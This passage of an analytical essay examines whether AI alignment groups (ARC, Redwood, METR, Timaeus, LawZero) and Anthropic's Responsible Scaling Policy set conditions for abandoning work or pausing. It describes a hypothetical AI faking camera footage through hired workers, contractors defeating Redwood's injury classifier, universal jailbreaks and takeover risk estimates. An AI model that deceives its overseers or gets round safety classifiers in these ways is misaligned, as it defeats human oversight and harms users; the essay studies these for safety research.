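Matolcsi next objected that a search for explanations has a limited budget and might use it on the wrong things. For example, a model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A search that rewarded deeper explanations could use up its budget rediscovering gravity before it reached anything related to deception. Christiano replied that ARC no longer plans to choose what to explain. A single explanation, about the size of the network, should capture all the structure the network has learned, and the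 estimator would handle the remaining detail with extra computation. ARC would still have to choose which facts about the outside world to include. This plan avoids most of the problem Matolcsi raised, but it makes the search harder because ARC now has to explain everything the network has learned. Christiano acknowledged that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps.

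Models also act through people and other programs. If an AI guarding a diamond hires workers, one could explain reassuring camera footage by saying that competent workers are doing what the AI wants. This explanation would be true whether the workers were guarding the diamond or faking the footage. Christiano agreed that this was a danger, particularly when an AI builds another AI, and said ARC does not promise to solve alignment for every later system.

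A more practical obstacle is that ARC's tools need to be in place from the start of training, but a company might prefer to keep building on a model it trained years earlier. As Matolcsi understood ARC's position, this could make the plan fail, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

### Two bets and a time window

In his 2026 announcement, Christiano reduced the agenda to two bets. The first is that good explanations exist for all computational phenomena, which he thought very likely. The second, riskier bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that a computer could search for explanations much as training searches for weights. He rated the chance of this as "less than 50-50".

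He gave ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals require finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extending the methods to real-world data, and answering questions about a model's behaviour that sampling cannot answer. Including smaller benefits, he estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. He considers this an exceptional return for a small organisation.

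Christiano wrote that because ARC is now pursuing a falsifiable technical idea, it may well discover within 6 to 12 months that the idea does not work. He wrote this in the summer of 2026, before he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation that September. The 6-to-12-month period therefore runs from around the beginning of 2027 to the summer of that year, or early September at the latest. As of early December 2026 it has not started, so the absence of a verdict means little. In November, the newest post ARC listed was still Winer's overview, which had appeared by May.

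Even in late 2027, silence from ARC would be only weak evidence of success. Christiano did not put a number on "significant probability", but suppose he meant 40 percent. ARC would then have a 10 percent chance of eventually succeeding, a 36 percent chance of failing and knowing it within the window, and a 54 percent chance of failing without knowing it by then. If the window closed without ARC concluding that it had failed, the chance of eventual success would rise to only about 16 percent.

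### A forecast without a promise to stop

Christiano's statement about timing is only a forecast, so ARC would not break a promise if it concluded in March 2027 that the riskier bet had failed and continued with it anyway. Because he spoke of a "significant probability", even a long wait for a verdict would not clearly prove him wrong.

Christiano came closer to a commitment in the discussion below his announcement. If a method does not scale as well as the training process itself, he wrote, "we're prepared to give up on it". This is a real condition for abandoning a method, and it matches the "train and explain" version of ARC's principle. A method would fail if, for example, a network ten times larger took 100 times as much compute to train and 10,000 times as much to explain. But Christiano set no date for the comparison and did not say how many sizes of network ARC would test. He was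 also talking about individual methods, so ARC could abandon one and try another within the same agenda.

Winer named a different warning sign. ARC believes it can convey a network's structure to an estimator through some form of compression, but it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. Finding good toy examples would be a huge win, he wrote, and "continued failure will be a huge red flag". This is direct, and outsiders could check whether ARC publishes such an example. But the condition is weak, because he didn't say how long the failure would have to continue, and a red flag might lead only to a discussion.

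Failure would be easiest to recognise on a definite task, such as predicting the accuracy of the 432-parameter AlgZoo network as well as sampling does with the same amount of computing. If ARC could not do this by September 2027, that would not refute the whole agenda, but it would be hard to explain away, because the network is tiny and its task is purely computational. Christiano himself has pointed out that if ARC fails in such settings, it can no longer blame brute facts about the world.

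The belief that explanations always exist is much harder to test. The matching sampling principle claims that a suitable estimator exists, and failing to find one can't prove that none exists. Matolcsi gives the example of the Hadamard conjecture, a simple statement about grids of +1s and −1s that most mathematicians expect to be true. ARC looked for a simple reason why it should be true and didn't find one. By Matolcsi's account, this more or less commits ARC to believing either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found. ARC could likewise say that any unexplained network has an explanation nobody has found. Only losing the bet that explanations are practical to find could reasonably end the programme, and Christiano's condition about scaling rightly concerns the resources needed to find them.

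Some parts of the plan are too vague for anyone to tell whether they have failed. ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen, and ARC's researchers think they can apply this well enough in practice. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which is supposed to detect when a model produces a good result for the wrong reason, is vaguer still. Winer wrote that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, that he could not begin to say how it would work, and that he doubted whether any of his colleagues could. ARC has mostly set it aside for now. It has also spent very little time recently on what a model should be aligned to, which Winer considers the most neglected part of the agenda. ARC deserves credit for admitting these gaps, but Christiano's window can apply only to the technical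 core. Even if the core succeeded, ARC would still have to solve several other problems to produce an aligned model.

ARC has not named anyone to judge the result. Christiano is one of its three board members. The other two, Buck Shlegeris and Ben Hoskin, are not on its list of researchers and could in principle act as a check on him. The OpenAI Foundation has also appointed Christiano to its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI, and he advises the US government part-time. A founder with important work elsewhere may find it easier to close a failing programme, but may also have less time to examine it.

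Admitting failure should be easier for Christiano than for most research leaders, because he has already told donors and recruits that failure is about 90 percent likely. His low estimate also makes it easier to continue after bad news. If a 10 percent chance of success justified the work in 2026, a 5 percent chance might still justify it in 2027, and he has not said how low the odds would have to fall before ARC should stop. Neither he nor Winer has said whether ARC would then close or look for another agenda.

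## Other alignment nonprofits: Redwood Research, METR, Timaeus and LawZero

MIRI ended a programme without having set a condition for ending it. ARC has forecast when it might learn that its approach has failed, but has not promised to act if it does. Four other nonprofits help show whether this lack of commitment is typical. Redwood Research, Timaeus and LawZero do technical research that they could abandon. METR mostly tests other organisations' models, so the relevant question is whether it changed its strategy. None of the four sells a frontier model or has to decide whether to pause developing one.

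### Redwood's story filter

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, began its first large project in August 2021, following a suggestion from Christiano. The staff wanted a language model that would continue a story without ever describing an injury. They chose injuries arbitrarily. They wanted a way to make a model avoid one kind of output almost without exception, because a single failure by a powerful system could be catastrophic.

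They used adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that a model gets wrong and developers train the model on them. One model, the generator, wrote a possible next sentence for a piece of fan fiction. A second, the classifier, estimated the chance that the sentence involved an injury. The generator kept producing sentences until the classifier accepted one.

In its September 2021 plan, Redwood Research set fairly concrete criteria for success. Nobody should be able to find a prompt that gave the system a noticeable chance of describing an injury, and people comparing filtered with unfiltered sentences should prefer the filtered one about half the time. Once the staff knew of no failures, they would offer outsiders a bounty for finding one. As a second step, Redwood would train a single generator to be just as safe without the filter.

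The plan was vaguer about how reliable the system had to be. Buck Shlegeris, then Redwood's chief technology officer, did not know how many "nines" of reliability to aim for (99.9 percent has three) and suggested aiming for enough "that we had to do something novel and interesting to get there". The staff also excused failures on text that the generator did not understand. They set no deadline and did not write down what they would do if the system kept failing.

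*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reported that, without a filter, about 2.4 percent of the generator's sentences involved an injury. A baseline classifier trained without adversarial examples cut this to about 0.003 percent, with almost no loss of quality. The team then added three sets of attacks to the training data: 1,492 that contractors wrote by hand, 12,514 automatic paraphrases of those, and 4,904 that contractors produced with an editing tool that suggested which words to change. The final classifier's failure rate was about 0.002 percent, which the team could not distinguish from the baseline's. The test had little room to show an improvement, since the baseline had missed only 2 of 2,447 injuries. Contractors took about twice as long to fool the final classifier as the baseline, so adversarial training did help against deliberate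 attacks.

In September 2022 Redwood Research conceded in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that it had fallen "well short" of its target. A colleague using the editing tool took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10 percent, low enough to let the sentence through. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks, which would not make it safer elsewhere. The team also apologised for the tone of its first announcement, which had made the project sound more successful than it was. Karnofsky, whom Redwood had listed with Christiano on its three-person board in October 2021, was among the critics who prompted the correction.

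However, the team thought its own choices could explain the failure, so it did not treat the result as evidence against adversarial training in general. The models were small, the contractors mostly wrote borderline cases, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with its best tool. These explanations are plausible, but nearly every first project contains enough mistakes to explain a bad result. A group that reasons this way therefore needs to decide beforehand which result would count against the approach. Redwood gave up the story task and continued adversarial training on simpler tasks that a computer could check. By spring 2023, outside critics understood that it had largely ended that work too.

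Redwood's leaders have since judged the project more harshly. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded years later with Greenblatt, Shlegeris says the project went "surprisingly badly" and had little influence. In late 2021, he and his colleagues thought it was going well enough to split Redwood between adversarial training and a new direction, a judgement he now considers premature. He also says he felt pressure to project strength because Redwood was competing with Anthropic for recruits. Competition for staff can therefore give a nonprofit a reason to overstate its results, even if it has no product to sell.

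### Redwood's interpretability research

The new direction was interpretability, the attempt to explain the computations inside a model. Redwood developed causal scrubbing, a method for scoring such explanations. Roughly, researchers replace the internal activity that an explanation treats as irrelevant and check how much of the model's performance remains. Redwood applied the method to explanations that various researchers had proposed, and the scores were unimpressive.

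Ryan Greenblatt studied how small language models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". He picked this task because it matters a good deal to a model's overall accuracy, whereas researchers often pick behaviour that looks easy to explain. He found a large collection of small rules and corrections that had no compact description. The only obvious way to reproduce the model's predictions was to train another model.

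By late 2022 both men had become pessimistic. That December, during a week's break in a Redwood training course, Shlegeris reconsidered the case for interpretability and found it much weaker than he had a year earlier. For most of the practical uses he and Greenblatt considered, there seemed to be an easier method that did not require a detailed explanation of the model. Shlegeris now thinks Redwood should not have done this research at all.

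This was better evidence for stopping than MIRI had in 2020. Redwood could score explanations numerically and had a specific question that Greenblatt could not answer. But by Shlegeris and Greenblatt's account, the poor scores "shook" them and a general rethink followed. They do not describe a score falling below a threshold they had set in advance. Most of Greenblatt's work was also never published, so other groups had little chance to learn from it.

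### METR's change of emphasis

METR, which began as ARC's evaluations team, measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. It is best known for its time horizons, which express a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It also helped develop the 2023 proposal behind companies' safety frameworks.

When Anthropic rewrote its framework in 2026, online discussion turned to whether METR had abandoned its earlier strategy. One critic argued that much of the AI safety community had backed an if-then plan. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which also tests models, would develop measurements for the "if", and people in companies and governments would write commitments for the "then". The critic had the rough impression that about 60 percent of the field's talent and funding had moved to such plans.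 Another participant replied that METR and Apollo had both moved substantially away from the strategy at least a year earlier. The critic asked what METR had moved to, saying it was unclear how measuring time horizons would make the world safer, though the critic thought helping people understand AI was useful.

A METR staff member answered that the organisation's broad reasoning had been "pretty constant". METR wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise, to improve the science of measuring risk, and to provide independent experts. If politicians became more willing to act, METR could help them act on better information. But the staff member added that their memory was not great and that they wouldn't be very surprised to learn they had once put more emphasis on conditional commitments.

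These accounts are compatible. Almost any work on testing AI models could help the world avoid a surprise, so METR could stop promoting conditional commitments without changing its stated aims. But this also means METR could never use those aims to judge that its strategy had failed. The staff member's outline contains none of the six elements of a kill criterion. METR could have tested the earlier strategy with a narrower condition. For example, it could have decided in 2023 to review the strategy if, by the end of 2025, no government had required companies to pause above a measured threshold.

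The participants also disagreed about how many people the strategy had drawn away from other AI safety work. The METR staff member said that only two or three current employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. Another participant recognised about half the staff as longtime members of the AI safety community and thought they would probably have worked on related projects otherwise. Much of this disagreement depends on whether one counts people who had already worked in the field or people who were likely to enter it. Either way, METR would need to know what its staff could have done elsewhere to judge whether its strategy was worth continuing.

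### Timaeus and its successor

Timaeus, which launched in October 2023, studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. It draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in models where many settings can produce the same behaviour. Its first agenda, developmental interpretability, was based on the idea that important structure appears in distinct phase transitions, which researchers could detect and examine.

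The founders came close to setting a date for judging the agenda. In 2023, on the funding site Manifund, they proposed a six-month project to assess its viability. They forecast success, expecting six months to be long enough "to confirm that DevInterp is a viable research program". In a later progress report on Manifund, they compared their work with the proposed tasks and noted what they had not finished.

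In February 2024 Timaeus reported how far it had resolved two main uncertainties. One was whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities in networks of a useful size. Timaeus and its collaborators had accurately estimated one of these quantities, a measure of a network's effective complexity, in simplified linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. The other was whether structure formed in phase transitions. They had found distinct stages in a language model with 3 million parameters, but the stages were not always quick in training steps, so the team began calling them "developmental stages". Timaeus concluded that enough important structure formed this way for the agenda to be viable.

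The founders had said from the start that they did not expect all structure to form in transitions, only enough to make transitions a useful organising principle, so they were not changing their standard after the fact. But they did not define "enough" with a number or an example of too little structure, so they could have defended almost any mixed result as a success.

In the February update, Timaeus also said it expected to have some idea by the middle of 2024 whether it could automate the discovery and analysis of circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular tasks. It aimed to analyse GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019, by the end of the year. In their review of 2024, Murfet, a mathematician who led research at Timaeus, and his colleagues reported that they had scaled key techniques to models with billions of parameters, which are at least as large as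 GPT-2. For 2025, Timaeus set the broader aim of developing techniques that could improve the safety of current and near-future frontier models.

In June 2026, Timaeus's leaders joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to form a larger nonprofit (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). It was first named Sequent and is now called Resolution. In its launch post, Resolution described a portfolio of research bets, "all of which could fail". It wants to remain independent of the AI companies partly because independence will make it easier to warn people loudly if it finds only obstacles to alignment.

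This is an unusually clear indication of what a research group would do if everything failed. But the post gives no date by which Resolution would conclude that it had found only obstacles, or rule for closing an individual bet. Closing one might also change little, since Resolution expects to pursue many at once. Research directors will run their own areas and report to Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, so outsiders know who is likely to make these decisions.

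Some of Resolution's funding is conditional, but the condition concerns growth. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant and the remaining $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also funded MIRI. Either progress towards alignment or evidence showing why alignment is hard would be an acceptable outcome of the grant. This should make it easier for Resolution to publish bad news, though its funder may find it harder to say when the organisation itself has failed.

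### LawZero's assumptions

LawZero is a Montreal nonprofit that computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025. It is developing what it calls Scientist AI, a system that predicts events without trying to influence them. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a paper by LawZero's researchers, proposes making the system highly intelligent while limiting both its goals and its means of acting.

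Bengio's team set out its safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). The training method distinguishes between a claim being true and somebody having made it, so that the system can learn from human writing without adopting the writers' goals and biases. It also never rewards the system for the effects of its answers on the world. A forecast of a bank run, for example, can cause one by worrying customers. If developers rewarded a predictor whenever its published forecasts came true, it could learn to make forecasts that cause the events they predict. LawZero's method is meant to remove that incentive. The team argues mathematically that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers.

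LawZero acknowledges in its July 2026 announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, that its formal argument rests on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or more capable agents built on top of the predictor. The team proposes experiments to test these assumptions, and the paper discusses falsifiability.

These experiments could give LawZero good reasons to change course, but the announcement does not specify which failed assumption would lead LawZero to redesign or abandon the system. This omission matters for a mathematical safety case because researchers can often keep a theorem true by adding another condition, even if nobody could build a useful system that met all the conditions.

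LawZero has also had a dated milestone. Particle News' *Yoshua Bengio Launches LawZero to Build Non-Agentic Scientist AI* reported in 2025 that the team would validate its approach on open-source models over the next 18 to 24 months, before seeking partnerships with industry and regulators. That period ends between December 2026 and June 2027, so LawZero is not yet late. The milestone is a condition for going ahead, but it sets no limit on how long LawZero would keep trying if validation failed. Large funders have not waited for the period to end, as LawZero has already announced a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany.

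### How typical MIRI and ARC are

The table compares Redwood's 2021 plan, Timaeus's February 2024 update and LawZero's July 2026 announcement.

| Element | Redwood | Timaeus | LawZero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | none for stopping; a description of success | none for stopping; a question about feasibility | none for stopping; assumptions that experiments could contradict |
| Measurement | people search for failures and compare quality | none for the feasibility question | proposed experiments |
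| Date | none | mid-2024 | none |
| Decider | none | none | none |
| Consequence | a bounty, if the filter succeeds | none | none |
| Exceptions | text the generator does not understand | none | none |

None of the three documents contains a full kill criterion, and neither do METR's outline or Resolution's launch post. MIRI and ARC look typical in this respect, although ARC's dated forecast of possible failure is unusual. Redwood and Timaeus wrote more about what success would look like.

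Redwood quit its interpretability research even without stated conditions for doing so. It lost faith in the work after about a year, on better evidence than MIRI had. But as at MIRI, the people who had led the work made the decision, and outsiders could not have predicted what would persuade them.

Six organisations are too few to describe alignment nonprofits in general. Suppose none of the six had a full kill criterion, even in private. A random sample of six would produce this result less than 2 percent of the time if half of all alignment nonprofits had one, and about 26 percent of the time if a fifth did. The result would therefore be decent evidence against the idea that most nonprofits set such conditions, but it would not rule out a sizeable minority that do.

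The sample is also not random. All six organisations are well known and publish a good deal about their plans, and several share people or funders. Christiano suggested Redwood's first project and sat on its board, and Shlegeris now sits on ARC's. The six may have picked up the same habits from one another, in which case they provide less evidence than six independent organisations would. Smaller groups might set stricter conditions because they have less money to spend on a failing idea, or they might run out of funding before anyone has to decide whether to abandon it.

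## Anthropic: the pause commitment of 2023 and its replacement in 2026

MIRI, ARC and the other nonprofits have never had to decide whether to hold back a frontier model. Anthropic, which trains and sells the Claude models, has had written conditions for holding one back since September 2023, as part of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. These conditions concern pauses in development and don't commit Anthropic to giving up any line of research. Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026.

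### The commitment of 2023

The general form came from a 2023 proposal by METR. METR asked each developer to state which capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up models until those protections improved. The proposal allowed an escape clause that a developer could use if less careful rivals pressed ahead.

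Anthropic's policy, published on 19 September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Models of that time needed ASL-2 safeguards, and a model that could, for example, give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon would need the stricter ASL-3. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outran its ability to follow the safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

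Anthropic could loosen the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. An ordinary commercial rival with weak safeguards would not have qualified, so Anthropic's commitment was stricter than METR's proposal required.

The first policy also set specific testing rules, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It relied on tests chosen in advance, which Anthropic had to repeat at least every three months. The tests had to leave a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, so that they would give warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous level.

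The largest gap was at ASL-4 and above. Anthropic (2026) later said it had deliberately left these levels mostly undefined, hoping to fill them in once it understood more capable models better. It also expected that some of the later safeguards would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve, and hoped that governments would be helping by then. The promise to pause was therefore most demanding for the models Anthropic had written least about. A pause would also matter most for those models if alignment turned out to be very hard, a possibility Anthropic had included in its 2023 scenarios.

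### Looser tests and a wider exception in October 2024

Version 2.0 kept the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", in the words of Anthropic's changelog, but changed how Anthropic would decide whether a model needed them. The company would have to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from each capability threshold, instead of running tests chosen in advance. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. The maximum interval between full assessments grew from three months to six. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure.

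Anthropic also downgraded one threshold. Under the first policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have needed stricter safeguards. Under version 2.0, the same level of ability would prompt only further testing and faster preparation.

An outsider can check a fixed test more easily than an argument, so in that respect the policy became vaguer. But the new rule also moved the burden of proof to Anthropic. If the company could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

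At the same time, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed the first policy. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous rule could be read as forbidding. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged, plausibly, that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe, and few companies publish such a list. In three of the four cases, though, its remedy included changing the wording of the rule. It also concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

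The most important change made the exception a true escape clause. In 2023 it had required something like a rogue state on the brink of causing a catastrophe. Now Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what other developers' models already caused. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

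### The safeguards that took effect in May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution, as it had not established that the model could help someone with modest skills make a chemical or biological weapon. But its models had begun to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. The main new measure was a set of classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic also tightened the security of its model weights.

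This is the best evidence that the policy could change what Anthropic did. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply, at a reasonable cost to the business. The burden of proof introduced in 2024 also worked, since mere doubt about the model was enough to trigger the safeguards.

The pause commitment, however, remained untested. Anthropic had the safeguards ready by the launch, so it did not have to hold the model back. Only a finished, valuable model whose safeguards were still months from ready would have tested the commitment. Anthropic mentions no such case in its review of the policy's first two and a half years.

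Two amendments shortly before the launch also made compliance easier. Until March 2025, Anthropic had committed to defining the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, so it would have had to publish ASL-4 tests at about the time it reached ASL-3. Version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March, dropped this requirement. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities do not fall into neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

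Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, eight days before the launch, and changed a footnote about security. ASL-3 had not required Anthropic to protect its model weights against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

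The reasoning is sensible, but Anthropic could have applied it when it rewrote the standard seven months earlier. Because Anthropic made the change a week before it had to meet the standard, an outsider can't tell whether it was correcting a mistake or weakening the standard to one it could meet. An independent review, which the guideline for clinical trials recommends, could have settled the question.

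### What replaced the pause in February 2026

The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that general commitment.

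Anthropic said it made the change because of a collective action problem. The old policy had required it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

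The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the industry should do. The difference is clearest for models that could help a well-funded team create a new biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that the model won't make a catastrophic attack significantly more likely. This would probably require security at around level 4 on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share policy proposals with governments. It writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Under the old policy, Anthropic had to pause if it fell short of the required safeguards, unless an exception applied, whereas it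 can now fall short of its own recommendation, explain why, and continue.

The explanation belongs in a Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report has to cover what the models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, which safeguards exist and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and what development or deployment may follow. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and appoint some of its directors. This lets people outside the management refuse, which is a stronger check than any that the nonprofits described.

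Outside review is required only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge the conclusions. Version 3.2, of April 2026, also lets the trust demand an outside review, and the choice of reviewer needs the trust's approval.

Anthropic also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It calls them "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress", as opposed to hard commitments. Some are quite precise, such as the goal to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched or beat everything its bug bounty participants could find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with five months of bug bounties. This goal had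 a measurement and a date, which most of the nonprofits' plans lacked, but it had no consequence for failure beyond having to report it.

### When Anthropic would still have to delay

Appendix A of the new policy contains two conditions under which Anthropic "will delay AI development and deployment as needed", although some press accounts suggested that the company had dropped pausing altogether. Both conditions apply only to highly capable models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating research, and both depend on what competitors are doing.

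| Situation | What Anthropic has committed to do |
| --- | --- |
| It has no highly capable model and will not have one imminently | strongly consider pausing if its models need to be safer |
| It has one, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
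| It has one, and it is unclear how close competitors are | strongly consider pausing |
| Competitors have them too, with strong evidence that all of them can show the risk is contained | delay until it matches or exceeds their safety |
| Competitors have them too, and at least one has weak or unproven safeguards | strongly consider pausing |
| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

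Both duties to delay apply only when there is strong evidence about other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to know which situation applies. Anthropic also doesn't have to match its careful competitors if even one other competitor is careless.

The duties can lapse partway through a delay. Suppose Anthropic is clearly ahead and pauses in January because it cannot show that a new model is safe. In April a rival finishes a comparable model with poor safeguards. Anthropic no longer has a lead, and not all of its competitors are careful, so it may resume even if it has made no progress on the problem that made it pause. Anthropic would call this sensible, because its pause would no longer keep the world from having such a model. But it means the pause protects the public only while Anthropic has no serious competition.

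Anthropic added the words "strongly consider" in version 3.1, in April 2026, after readers had asked for clarification. It said the words made explicit a freedom it already had. A promise to "strongly consider" something is nearly impossible to break, as is the invented nonprofit's promise to "reassess".

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the policy is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and most of it depends on a flexible standard of "strong argument". This is slightly overstated, because Anthropic would be breaking its word if it were far ahead with a highly capable model, had no strong argument that the model was safe, and continued anyway. But Anthropic itself would judge whether those three conditions held.

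### Redefining the automated-research threshold

Both duties to delay depend on the threshold for automating research, so its wording matters more than anything else in the policy. Anthropic has changed that wording four times since introducing the threshold.

| Date | When a model crosses the threshold |
| --- | --- |
| October 2024 | it can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | two levels: it can fully automate entry-level AI research, or it can dramatically speed up scaling |
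| February 2026 | it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| April 2026 | the same doubling, which Anthropic clarified to mean progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI is plausibly behind a doubling of the overall pace that seems likely to lead to further acceleration |

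On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Version 3.0 had no separate threshold for entry-level research, so Anthropic no longer had to make that determination. The old threshold would also have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models, and the new Risk Reports still cover that risk in their own section.

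The April clarification turned out to be important. METR later spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that employees using the most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The actual pace of progress had roughly doubled. Such self-reports are unreliable, but if the threshold had meant a doubling of productivity, Anthropic would almost certainly have passed it much earlier. Its choice is still defensible, because the danger comes from how quickly models improve, which depends on more than each researcher's output.

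The July revision made clear that the threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as before, not just twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic measures the pace by multiplying gains. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain, so doubling the pace means two such gains in a year, or 81-fold. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI kept it at ninefold, AI would have doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, since two years at threefold also make ninefold. But the pace would be no faster than before, so Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic argued that a steady pace might stay steady, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the beginning of runaway self-improvement.

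Anthropic had good reasons for both revisions, but both made the doubling harder to reach, and the company made them within five months, while its own research was speeding up. In one respect, the July wording makes the threshold easier to meet, because it counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Anthropic can therefore declare the threshold crossed before it has the data to prove it.

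### The August Risk Report and the declaration of November

In its latest Risk Report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It did not plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appeared to be stronger than its best public one. Anthropic did not pause or slow its development in general, and it went on to train two more internal models by October.

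On automated research, Anthropic reported that leading indicators showed progress speeding up "by less than a factor of 2", just short of the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

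METR had been harsher about the first Risk Report. It wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

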